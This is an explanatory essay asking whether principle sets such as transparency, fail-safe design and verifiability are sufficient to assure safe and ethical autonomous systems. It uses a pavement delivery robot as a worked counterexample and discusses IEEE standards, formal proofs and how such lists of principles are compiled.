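# Completeness of Principle Sets for Assuring Safe and Ethical Autonomous Systems

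## What is a set of principles for autonomous systems, and what would make it complete?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without a human choosing each action. Examples include driverless cars, survey drones and wheeled robots that deliver groceries. Since no operator approves each action, the people who build, license and live beside such a system need some other reason to rely on it. Engineers, standards bodies and governments often respond with a short list of principles that the system, or its makers, should meet. Aviation engineers have claimed that meeting every principle on their field's list is enough to justify approval, while some philosophers doubt that any list can be complete. "Complete" has at least three meanings, and a list can be complete in one sense but badly deficient in another.

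Autonomy comes in degrees. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, use a scale that runs from no autonomy, where an operator does everything, to full autonomy, where the system never needs human intervention. They also separate the level of autonomy from its scope. For example, one robot vacuum cleaner only crosses a room and avoids obstacles, while another also schedules its own cleaning. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, treats the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated as the defining feature of autonomy. This ability makes it hard to be confident in a system. It also explains why the lists consist of principles, since nobody can write out the right behaviour for situations that nobody has foreseen.

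### A robot on the pavement

Pavement delivery robots are a convenient example because people already share streets with them. *Delivery Robots*, a guide from the British walking charity Living Streets, describes them as small wheeled boxes that navigate by cameras, sensors and GPS, usually at up to 4 mph in the UK. *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026) reports that they typically have around 12 cameras. Starship Technologies, the industry leader, told Warnes that its robots had made more than 11 million trips worldwide.

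One such robot might deliver groceries in a British city centre. It has to find the edges of the pavement and its own position between them, which can be difficult because pavements and weather vary. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) uses a parcel robot that sometimes cannot detect the boundary as its example of a safety-critical system. The grocery robot's designers therefore state an operational design domain, meaning the conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) in which they intend the robot to work. This might be the pavements of the city centre, in daylight and dry weather, at no more than 4 mph.

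### From a principle to evidence

A principle is a short, general statement of what a system, or the people who build or run it, must achieve or respect. According to Dstl, published lists of ethical principles for AI tend to cover the same themes: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. A principle such as "avoid harm" is too general to test a robot against, so engineers first have to turn it into requirements, which are specific, checkable statements about one system.

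Suppose the principle is "do not obstruct pedestrians". A requirement for the grocery robot might be to clear a passage 90 centimetres wide within five seconds when a wheelchair user approaches (the figures are invented). The evidence could be logs from street trials that record the width of the passage and the time taken to clear it. Verification checks whether the robot meets the requirement, and validation checks whether the requirement is the right one. For example, a wheelchair user may well object that 90 centimetres is too narrow, or that five seconds is too long to wait in a crossing while the lights are changing.

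For conventional systems, Dstl describes a fairly clean flow from high-level intent to precise low-level requirements, which lets engineers work back up from easily tested details to the behaviour of the whole system. With AI, the flow is much less precise. Part of what the designers want is never written as a requirement and is instead expressed through training data, such as examples of slowing down near obstacles. A good deal of the intent can therefore be lost between the principle and the evidence, even when both seem sound.

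Assurance means giving justified confidence, through evidence and argument, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary standard for the field, ties the word to a claim: assurance is "grounds for justified confidence" that the claim has been or will be achieved. An assurance case is the structured argument that links such a claim, through sub-claims, to evidence. Where the claim is about safety, engineers speak of a safety case. A very small one for the robot needs five lines:

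1. Claim: within its operational design domain, the robot is safe enough for the pedestrians around it.
2. Sub-claim: it does not hit people.
3. Sub-claim: it does not force people into the road.
4. Side claim: these are the only ways in which it could seriously endanger a pedestrian.
5. Evidence: track tests and street logs for line 2, trials with wheelchair users for line 3, and a hazard analysis (a systematic search for sources of harm) for line 4.

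Line 4 is the one people leave out. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) argues that when an argument goes item by item through a list, such as a list of hazards, the parent claim follows only if there is evidence that the list is complete. Where developers lack that evidence, tools could insert an unsupported side claim reading "something missing here" to keep reminding them of the gap.

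For the grocery robot, line 4 is probably false. *Delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026), a letter to the transport secretary from the chief executive of the charity Living Streets, warns that white canes and guide dogs do not reliably detect the robots. A blind pedestrian could fall over a robot that has stopped correctly and is blocking nobody. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this a defeater, a condition that, if true, undermines an argument (the word is also used for a condition that cancels a rule). Anyone who approves a system because it meets a list of principles is relying on their own version of line 4, even if they have not written it down.

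### Coverage, sufficiency and determinacy

Coverage is how many of the relevant kinds of harm and concern a set addresses. For the delivery robot, these include collisions and blocked pavements, but also ethical hazards, meaning possible sources of psychological, social or environmental harm. Examples are a dozen cameras passing people's front doors and the loss of work for couriers, of whom Warnes counts hundreds of thousands in the UK. Coverage always depends on which concerns somebody has already listed. It is also easy to achieve, because a list that includes the words "privacy" and "livelihoods" covers both, however little it requires.

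Sufficiency is a stricter requirement. A set is sufficient for a claim if the claim must hold for any system in the stated context that meets every principle. A narrow set can be sufficient for a narrow claim. If the claim is only that the robot never injures anyone by running into them at speed, principles about speed and braking might be enough, and privacy would be irrelevant.

A set of principles is determinate if it settles what to do when the principles conflict or when it is unclear how they apply. Fisher and colleagues describe a car that crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. "Obey traffic rules" and "avoid collisions" both belong on any sensible list, but the list is indeterminate until somebody ranks them. People also rank them differently. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2020 that German law does not allow drivers to break the speed limit even to save a life.

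Software engineers face the same problem at the level of requirements, and many have given up on absolute completeness. Zowghi and Gervasi (2003) write in *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution* that "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself." Engineers can, however, define completeness relative to something else. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024), a paper on requirements for automated driving, suggests measuring it against the outcome of a hazard analysis. The most exact version, in van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, is sufficiency with goals in place of the claim. Under this definition, a specification is complete with respect to a set of goals if one can prove all the goals from the specification and the known properties of the domain.

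### What sufficiency commits one to

Write P for the set of principles, C for the claim, and K for the context, meaning the systems under consideration and the conditions in which they work. A system meets a principle if it keeps to it in every situation that K contains. Then:

P is sufficient for C in K if and only if every system in K that meets all the principles in P also satisfies C.

The form resembles a well-known formula by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, which *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives as K, S ⊢ R. It means that domain assumptions K and a specification S together entail the stakeholders' requirements R. Both statements include the background conditions, so if those conditions change, the conclusion may no longer follow, even if the specification or the list of principles stays the same.

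The definition covers every system, so a single counterexample shows that a set is incomplete. A counterexample is a system, real or imagined, that meets every principle in the set but still should not be approved. Finding many well-behaved systems that meet the principles does not prove the set complete, because another system might meet them too and behave badly.

The grocery robot could meet both principles in a set of two and still not be safe enough. Suppose "Keep off the road" forbids it to leave the pavement, and "Keep clear" forbids it to move within half a metre of a person. The robot meets a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement between parked cars and a wall. It stops and stays on the pavement, as the principles require. The wheelchair user cannot get past and, with no dropped kerb nearby, has to turn back or bump down into traffic.

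The same mechanism also arises in practice. According to Living Streets' letter, operators program the robots to stay on the pavement, so they block the way where there is no room to pass. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites reported incidents in which a robot blocked a dropped kerb and kept a wheelchair user from getting out of the street.

The obvious repair is to add a third principle, "leave a way past", which requires the robot always to leave pedestrians room to get by. This removes the counterexample, and it would make the set sufficient for "safe enough" if line 4 of the safety case were true. But if a second pedestrian is close behind the robot on the same narrow pavement, the robot has to break one of the principles. It could reverse past that person and break "keep clear", drop off the kerb between two parked cars and break "keep off the road", or sit still and break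 "leave a way past". The robot can satisfy any two of the principles here but not all three, so a reviewer who compared them in pairs would find nothing wrong. Zowghi and Gervasi criticise much of the research on inconsistent requirements for assuming that contradictions occur only between pairs. They also describe a general trade-off, in which adding requirements to make a specification more complete can make it inconsistent, and deleting some to restore consistency can make it incomplete again.

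If K contains only robots that make deliveries on pavements where this squeeze can happen, then no robot in K meets all three principles. None can therefore meet all three and fail the claim, so under the formal definition the set is sufficient for this claim and for any other. If K also includes robots that make no deliveries, those robots do meet all three. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* cites the engineers' joke that the safest parcel delivery robot never leaves the garage. Sufficiency is therefore worth having only if some useful system can meet the set. Adding a principle can never make a sufficient set insufficient, which is why lists tend to grow, but each addition may make the set less determinate or less useful. Possible fixes here are to rank the three principles or to limit the context to pavements wide enough that the squeeze never arises.

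### Sufficient for which claim, and where

Calling the robot "safe enough" involves a social judgement as well as a technical one. ISO/IEC/IEEE define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so people in two cities could reasonably disagree about whether the same injury figures are acceptable. "Ethically acceptable" is a broader claim. A robot that never touches or blocks anyone may still film passers-by who have not agreed to it, so a set of principles that is sufficient to support the safety claim can be insufficient to support the ethical claim about the same robot.

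Whether a system is legal to deploy is a separate question from whether it is safe or ethical. England's Highways Act 1835 bans carriages from pavements, and nobody has settled whether a delivery robot is a carriage. Ministers had not approved any pavement robot operations in the UK by May 2026, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026), though robots were already running in Sheffield, Leeds, Bristol and elsewhere. In July the Department for Transport announced that it intended to trial them under new powers, and promised in UK Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026) to study the effect on vulnerable pedestrians. The powers would let ministers "temporarily modify or disapply legislation", according to the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), so an unlawful robot could become lawful without any change to its hardware or software.

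Whether a list is complete also depends on context. The workshop report *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) concludes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and is never settled "once and for all". A list that suits a quiet suburb may fail on a university campus, where cyclists share the paths. A list written with a single robot in mind might also not cover problems that several cause together. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports on a morning when several robots together blocked a pavement.

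### Having the right list and meeting it

Possession concerns whether a particular system meets the principles, not whether they are the right ones. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument valid only if the truth of its premises guarantees its conclusion, and sound only if it is valid and its premises are also true. Sufficiency corresponds to validity, since the claim follows if the robot meets the principles. Possession corresponds to the truth of the premise that the robot does meet them. Approval requires both sufficiency and possession, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

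A recent dispute shows how easy it is to confuse a fault in a robot with a fault in its list of principles. The charity Living Streets published a video of a Starship robot colliding with an 18-year-old wheelchair user. Starship accused the charity of selective editing and, according to the young woman, claims that she moved into the robot's path. She replies that dropped kerbs are there for wheelchair users and that she cannot avoid them. If the robot broke a principle against moving too close to people, the incident shows a fault in the robot rather than the list. But if it followed every principle and still collided with her, the fault is in the list, and every other robot that follows the same list shares it.

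Developers need to know which of the two they are dealing with before they pay for more tests, and regulators need to know before they write a list into law. Certifiers, the independent bodies that check systems against the rules, can establish possession carefully and still approve a dangerous system if the list is wrong. Pedestrians live with the result, sometimes without warning. Living Streets reports that a robot hub opened in a Sheffield scout hut without notice to residents, and that a council official found it by accident while checking the building's access as a polling station.

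## Are transparency, fail-safe design and verifiability enough?

Engineers' lists of principles for autonomous systems often include transparency, fail-safe design and verifiability. Transparency means that people can find out what the system did and why. Fail-safe design means that the system enters a safe state when part of it fails. Verifiability means that someone can check the system against its requirements. A city could reasonably require all three before allowing a delivery robot on its pavements, but a robot can meet all three and still be one the city should refuse.

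### Transparency

Transparency is the most common principle in AI ethics guidelines, appearing in 73 of the 84 sets in a survey cited by Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) in *IEEE P7001*. The definitions are mostly vague and differ between sets. Winfield and colleagues needed a testable definition because they were drafting a standard for IEEE, an international engineers' organisation. They define transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. IEEE (2022) published the finished standard as IEEE 7001-2021.

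Different people need different information, so the standard has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the feature that each level requires. Level 1 mostly requires features that well-designed robots already had in 2021 or could easily add. Some higher levels require techniques that were still being researched.

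The drafters' shortened version of the accident investigators' scale, for robots only, is as follows. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors and other moving parts |
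| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, plus the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The grocery robot would reach level 2 if it saved its camera footage and a time-stamped log of sensor readings, remote commands and motor signals, all in the manufacturer's own format. Starship and the young wheelchair user disagree about who moved into whose path, and a level 2 record could probably settle that. But finding out why a robot waited on a dropped kerb would take level 4. The IEEE Standards Association, in *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, makes the same complaint about driverless cars, whose event recorders showed "only what went wrong, not why".

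The robot gets similar marks on the other scales. An app tells customers how the robot will behave (users, level 1). The robot looks like a robot and announces itself as one, and a label shows where its sensors are and links to a notice about the data it keeps (public, level 2). The maker gives certifiers a description of the system and how it validated the design (level 2), and lawyers can read its ethical risk assessment (level 2). These marks are close to those Winfield and colleagues give an imaginary robot teddy bear. For an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, which does not have to cross roads, they require level 3 for investigators and certifiers and level 4 for lawyers. Level 2 therefore looks low for a machine that shares pavements with the public.

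The standard does not specify which levels a delivery robot needs. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot whose only transparency measure is a user manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and they want the appropriate levels to be chosen through an ethical risk assessment. A city therefore learns very little from the claim that a robot is transparent unless the claim also specifies to whom and at what level.

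It is also unclear whether designers can apply the levels. For *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 people who build automated systems and showed each of them one of the first three levels for users, in a scenario taken from the standard's appendices. Only four found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven found it inappropriate. Asked whether a system provided "accessible information", which is level 1, a software engineer with 30 years' experience replied, "Nope, can't answer that question". The sample was small and the scenarios were about content moderation and credit scoring, so the results may not carry over to robots. I expect less disagreement about the investigators' scale, because it is easier to check whether a system has a recorder than whether an explanation is accessible.

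A robot could get the top score on every transparency scale and still behave badly, because transparency only requires an honest account of its behaviour. Schor and colleagues call transparency a means to other ends, such as accountability. Transparency can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, and note that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. For example, the grocery robot's footage that helps an investigator after a collision also shows people standing at their front doors.

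### Fail-safe design

Designers of fail-safe systems assume that something will go wrong. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) traces failures to environmental stress, component wear and the system's inadequate models of its surroundings. Worn components are often fairly easy to detect. A robot can compare a wheel's speed with the current its motor draws, or check whether a camera has sent the same picture for two seconds. An inadequate model is harder to detect, because every sensor may be working while the robot's map shows a pavement where workmen have since dug a trench.

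After detecting a failure, the robot has to reach a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing unacceptable harm. For a pavement robot, the obvious choice is to stand still with its lights flashing until a remote operator takes over. Stopping for every minor fault would make the robot useless, so designers also rely on graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working with reduced abilities. After losing one of its 12 cameras, the grocery robot might slow to 2 mph, avoid road crossings and head back to its depot.

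Some systems have no safe state they can enter immediately after a failure. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air, so it has to keep flying on whatever still works until it finds somewhere to land. A ventilator that stops may kill the patient. Such systems need enough backup components and power to keep essential functions going, which is more expensive than a brake. Even a pavement robot, which can safely stop on a wide pavement, is dangerous if it stops in the middle of a road.

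A fail-safe stop can also be dangerous on the pavement. On 12 September 2025 in West Hollywood, a delivery robot repeatedly swerved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports an explanation from the robot's maker, Serve Robotics. The robot's software predicts where pedestrians want to go so that the robot can give way to them, but it had put the robot in Chaney's way instead. The robot then sensed somebody very close and came to a full stop, "which is considered its fail-safe state". Chaney was accelerating to get round it and ran into it. The prediction was faulty, but by the company's account the stop worked as intended, and the stop caused the collision.

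IEEE's standard on fail-safe design took seven years. *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (IEEE, 2017) authorised the project in June 2017 and gave October 2019 as the completion date. The ballot on the draft ran from November 2023 to March 2024, according to the working group's chair, Wallace, in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*. IEEE approved the standard in May 2024 and published it on 5 July as IEEE 7009-2024 (IEEE, 2024).

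Under the 2017 plan, the standard was to give certifiers a scale for rating how safely a system fails, from weak to strong, along with guidance on improving systems that did badly. The scope statement published with the finished standard (IEEE, 2024) omits the scale and the guidance but keeps the rest of the plan's wording, which describes a technical baseline of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms. StandICT, a European catalogue of standards, still has the omitted text in its entry for the standard, which may mislead buyers. Wallace calls the published standard a "requirement-based framework", which suggests that designers get requirements to meet instead of a grade. A city that wanted to rank two robots by how safely they fail would probably have to devise its own scale. Dropping the planned scale may have been sensible, because it would be hard to write one that suited both drones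 and ventilators.

A follow-on project, IEEE 7009.1, covers systems already in service. IEEE authorised this *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* in November 2024 and has not yet finished it. The standard is meant to define the capabilities needed to intervene when a running system behaves anomalously. The interventions would be part of a safety management system, the routine an operator follows to watch for hazards and act on them. Wallace's search terms for the project's literature include near misses, root causes and learning from incidents.

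This could add a good deal for delivery robots. Policy Options reports that in 2021, observers on a university campus in Arizona recorded 40 dangerous near misses between robots and pedestrians in five days, and that the robots were to blame in most cases. A robot can cause a near miss with every component working, so an operator who logged only component failures could easily overlook these incidents.

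### Verifiability

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, argues that designers should build verifiability in from the start by choosing components that people can inspect. Engineers have three main ways to check a system. In a formal proof, they write a mathematical model of the system and a precise property, then show that the property holds in every situation the model allows. In simulation, they run the robot's software in a virtual street, perhaps many thousands of times. In physical testing, they put the real robot on a pavement, which is slow and can be dangerous early in development.

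Suppose a requirement says that the robot must stop within 1.5 metres (all the figures here are invented). If it travels at speed v, its brakes act after a delay t and it then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a.

At 4 mph, v is about 1.8 metres per second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, d is about 1.2 metres. A slower robot stops sooner, so this proves that the robot meets the requirement at every speed up to 4 mph, if the values for the delay and deceleration are right.

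Simulation and physical testing can check those two assumptions. In a crowded virtual street, the robot's processor might have to track so many people that the delay grows to half a second, which increases the stopping distance to about 1.7 metres. On a steep, gritty pavement, testers might find that the brakes manage only half the assumed deceleration, which increases the distance to almost 2 metres. In both cases the proof is still valid, but its assumptions don't match the real robot. The engineers can correct the model and try the proof again, perhaps with a lower speed limit. The proof also shows that the worst case combines full speed, a busy processor and a slope, so the testers know which street tests to run first.

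The methods' results are more credible when they agree, and a disagreement means there is a mistake in the model, the simulator, the test or the requirement. Luckcuck calls the difference between engineers' models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap". Simulation may not need to be very realistic to help with this. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test. However, the researchers already knew which bugs they were looking for, so the result is weaker evidence that simulation would have found them in advance.

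How easy a system is to verify depends heavily on how it makes decisions. A rule-based system contains explicit rules, such as "if anything is within half a metre, stop". An engineer can read the rules, and a program can work through the combinations of conditions and report any in which the robot keeps moving when it should not. A learned component, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, has no such rules to inspect, only a very large number of numerical settings adjusted by training. There is also usually no complete requirement to check the network against, because nobody can write down exactly what a wheelchair looks like in every light and from every angle. Engineers can test narrower properties, such as whether two images that look identical to a person can get different labels.

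Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems*, wrote that most people in the field considered machine learning systems impossible to verify for safety-critical use. One difficulty was that a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when it was checked. Developers can avoid this by freezing the network before the robot leaves the factory, but they still lack a complete requirement to verify it against.

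Luckcuck recommends using rules for high-level decisions and confining learned components to jobs that suit them, such as vision. The rest of the system should keep their mistakes from spreading. A simple distance sensor could stop the grocery robot whenever anything came within half a metre, even if the neural network failed to recognise it as a person.

Fisher and colleagues' 2020 certification framework similarly divides an autonomous system into three layers. The bottom layer handles immediate reactions, such as braking. The middle layer applies explicit rules, such as traffic rules. The top layer applies more general principles when the rules don't cover a situation or should be overridden. Certifiers can then look for different evidence about each layer instead of applying one test to the whole system. They may also need to check the system's reasons for acting. A car that speeds because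 it has calculated that nothing else will prevent a crash may have no fault, or a different one from a car that speeds because it has stored the wrong speed limit.

### Cheaper proofs

In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reported that formally verified code was still so expensive that developers rarely used it in production. That is changing quickly. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026).

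Nobody has to read Claude's proofs or take its word that they are correct. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that language models suit this work because a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects any that are invalid, so a mistake only means the model has to try again. People still need to read the statement of what Claude proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They establish that each program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

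Ruling out memory errors is valuable because attackers exploit them. But a program that turned every photograph into a blank image could satisfy the same property. If the grocery robot's cameras depended on that program, the robot would be unable to see the street even though the proofs were correct. The project is good evidence that proofs about ordinary software are getting easier to produce. It is much weaker evidence about neural networks, and no evidence that anybody has chosen the right property to prove for a robot. As proofs get easier, choosing what to prove will become a larger part of verification.

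### A robot that meets all three principles

To make the grocery robot a fair counterexample, suppose it has been improved. Its log now gives the reasons for its decisions, which meets level 4 of transparency for accident investigators. It detects faults in its sensors, motors and brakes, then stops and calls an operator. A machine-checked proof shows that its decision rules always stop it when anything is within half a metre, and simulations and street trials support the proof's assumptions. The robot is now transparent, fail-safe and verifiable by any ordinary reading, but it can still go wrong in at least three ways.

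First, the robot can trap people by stopping, as it did on the narrow pavement. This time, a wheelchair user crossing the road comes within half a metre of it, and it stops on the dropped kerb, as it was proven to do. She cannot move away without going back into traffic, so the robot stays there while the lights change. The log accurately records the reason as "person within half a metre". Girma (2020) had a similar experience while walking with a guide dog. A robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there while she waited for it to go round them.

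The missing principle is that a safe state must be safe for everybody nearby, including people who cannot step round the robot. A narrower version would require the robot to leave a way past. The existing three principles may even make the problem worse. It is much easier to prove that a robot always stops than that it moves out of the way sensibly, so a developer who values verifiability has a reason to choose the behaviour that traps people.

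"Fail-safe" can be read narrowly, as keeping only the robot and its cargo safe, or broadly, as keeping other people safe too. The narrow reading is in commercial use, since Serve used the term for the stop that Chaney ran into. A defender could reasonably choose the broad reading, because nothing in the word "safe" restricts it to the robot and its cargo, and then a stop that strands somebody in the road was never safe. But "fail-safe" would then mean roughly "causes no unacceptable harm when something fails", and somebody would still have to work out whose harm counts and how much is acceptable. The broad reading also covers only failures, and at the dropped kerb nothing has failed and the robot is following its rule.

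Second, the robot can put much more risk on some streets than on others. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips a year in two districts of equal population, and the safety requirement allows ten injuries per 100,000 trips. The first district has narrow pavements and contains the depot, so it gets 90,000 trips, with one injury per 10,000. The second has wide pavements and gets 10,000 trips, with one injury per 50,000. The expected total is 9.2 injuries a year, which is within the limit. But nine are in the first district and 0.2 in the second, so people in the first face 45 times the risk.

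The fleet's operator could be transparent by publishing these figures, and a verifier could confirm that the fleet meets the requirement. Better braking would reduce the total without necessarily changing the ratio. The missing principle is fairness in who bears the risk. A requirement that capped the risk in each district would catch the problem, but someone would first have to decide that the distribution matters.

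Third, the robot can reliably do the wrong job. A council hires the fleet to bring food to people who cannot get to the shops. The contract defines a delivery as arriving outside the address and unlocking the lid when the customer enters a code. The robot does this every time. Some customers cannot manage the steps down from their front doors, so the robot waits ten minutes, logs a missed collection and takes their food away. Engineers could prove that it always follows this procedure.

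Fisher and colleagues call a system reliable to the extent that it meets its requirements consistently, and they deliberately do not address what makes a decision good. That is a reasonable limit for a paper on verification, but it means that reliability in this sense cannot rule out this robot. The missing principle is that the task must be worth doing and suit the people it is for. Validation checks this. IEEE 7001 calls for the maker to show certifiers how it validated the system, so a careful certifier might notice that no housebound person had taken part in the trials. But the maker could still earn the level by giving a complete and honest account of poor validation.

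Transparency would eventually help people discover all three faults, because the logs would show the robot waiting at the kerb, the injuries clustering in one district and the food going back to the depot. But discovering a fault does not correct it, and none of the three principles requires anyone to read the logs or gives the wheelchair user a way to make the operator change the rule. A fourth gap is therefore responsibility, because no named person or organisation has the duty and the power to act. A safety management system like the one 7009.1 describes could fill part of this gap for safety problems, if it requires operators to act on what they find.

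### Necessary conditions

The best reply to the counterexample is that the three principles were meant only as necessary conditions. On this view, a robot must satisfy all three to get approval, but it may also need to pass other tests.

This is largely right about what the engineers intended. Winfield and Jirotka describe ethical principles in general as a "necessary foundation for ethical governance, but only the first step". IEEE 7001 leaves its most important decision, how transparent a system needs to be, to a separate ethical risk assessment, and its companion standards cover other concerns, such as algorithmic bias. The counterexample therefore refutes a council officer who grants a permit after checking only for transparency, fail-safe design and verifiability, but not the engineers themselves.

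On this reply, the list can justify refusing a system but not approving one, because its principles are only necessary conditions. Early refusals can still save a lot of money. A certifier who finds that a robot keeps no log, or that its makers cannot say how it behaves when a camera fails, can send it back before paying for street trials. Approval needs an additional argument that nothing important is missing, which more certificates of the same kind would not provide.

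It is also doubtful that the three principles are strictly necessary. Winfield and colleagues accept that providing the lowest level of transparency to a single group might be adequate for some harmless uses. A drone in flight may have no safe state to move to, so a regulator who insisted on one would have to ground every drone. If verifiability meant formal proof of the whole system, it would exclude most robots that recognise pedestrians with a neural network, and the alternatives might be worse at recognising them. The principles are plausible as necessary conditions only if somebody specifies how much of each a given kind of system needs. The grocery robot, for example, might need to log its reasons, stop where it leaves the kerb clear, and have its braking rules formally proved and its vision system extensively tested.

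## How are sets of principles drawn up, and what does each method add?

The case that a list of principles is complete depends partly on how people made the list. They might count which principles recur across other lists, have experts extend existing standards, review the technical literature, or work from hazards and practical experience. Aviation engineers have distilled properties from their field's standards, and governments have consulted the public.

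The grocery robot's faults provide a rough test of the list of principles each method produces. The robot trapped a wheelchair user by stopping on a dropped kerb, the fleet exposed one district to 45 times the risk of another, and housebound customers who could not manage the steps lost their food. A list that doesn't cover these faults has a gap, but covering them is an easy test to pass because the faults are already known.

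### Counting agreement

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) surveyed 84 sets of principles and found transparency in 73 of them. Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues (2021) summarise its results in *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, a white paper on robots in hazardous places such as nuclear plants. The guidelines converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility, and privacy. Six others were less common: beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity. All the guidelines predate ChatGPT, so the survey records what organisations cared about before most people had used a chatbot.

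Counting takes little effort and can expose an unusual omission. A company whose list leaves out privacy, for example, should explain why. Luckcuck and colleagues treat the survey's principles as a starting point for assessing a particular system, which seems about right.

However, agreement is poor evidence that a list is sufficient. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena sampled documents, but sufficiency is a claim about systems, and no number of documents can show that a robot which meets five principles will keep off dropped kerbs. If most authors include privacy, that is a reason to include it too, but not a reason to think they remembered everything else. Counting documents misses any concern that no author thought of, however important it is.

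The lists are probably not independent either. People who write guidelines read other guidelines, so a principle can spread because it is familiar. Dstl's guide gives the same five themes as the survey, but they may well come from the survey, in which case the guide does not count as a separate source.

Agreement on a word can also hide disagreement about what it requires. "Fairness" might mean equal injury rates in both districts, equal access to deliveries, or a pedestrian detector that works equally well for everyone, and only the first of these addresses the uneven risk. "Non-maleficence" covers the trapped wheelchair user if trapping her counts as harm. But a principle that broad mostly restates that the robot should be safe, and engineers still have to identify the harms.

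The cut-off between common and less common principles creates a more specific gap. A city that adopted only the five convergent principles would leave out beneficence, the obvious ground for objecting to a robot that takes food away from housebound people. Concerns that affect few people, such as the danger a parked robot poses to somebody with a white cane, are always likely to rank low in a count.

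### Experts extending existing standards

The white paper appeared on 14 June 2021. Three of its six authors worked at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, and the other three were academics. They wrote it as an add-on to existing standards for robotics, control systems and safety-critical software, which set out good practice in those areas but give no guidance on autonomy. The authors therefore kept the established practice and added what changes when software makes the decisions. In shortened form, their seven main recommendations are:

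1. Assure both the hardware and the software.
2. Include ethical hazards in hazard assessments, alongside safety and security.
3. Combine several methods of verification and validation, and use the strongest on the components that matter most.
4. Make autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible.
5. Define clearly the tasks and missions that the system will perform.
6. Check the system during operation as well as beforehand.
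7. Make requirements traceable through design and development into the deployed system.

Recommendations 3 and 4 develop transparency and verifiability. The additions are hardware, ethical hazards, mission definition, checks during operation, and traceability, though the last two could reasonably count as extensions of verifiability.

None of the seven principles in the summary is about failing safely, though one remark says that task definitions could include potential failure modes. The full paper, which has 42 numbered principles, does cover the subject. For example, it calls for designers to define fallback tasks that either recover from a failure or take the system to a fail-safe state. A reader who used only the summary would miss this, so shortening a list of principles can create a gap that the full list does not have.

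**Hardware.** Radiation can damage a robot's metal parts, plastic insulation, lubricants and electronics, each in a different way. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend analysing the radiation the robot will meet and combining the results with the mission's length and forecast dose to estimate how long each part will last. Monitors on the robot can then use these estimates to report its condition. The grocery robot meets no radiation, but its maker could similarly estimate how long its brakes will last after a winter of rain and road salt.

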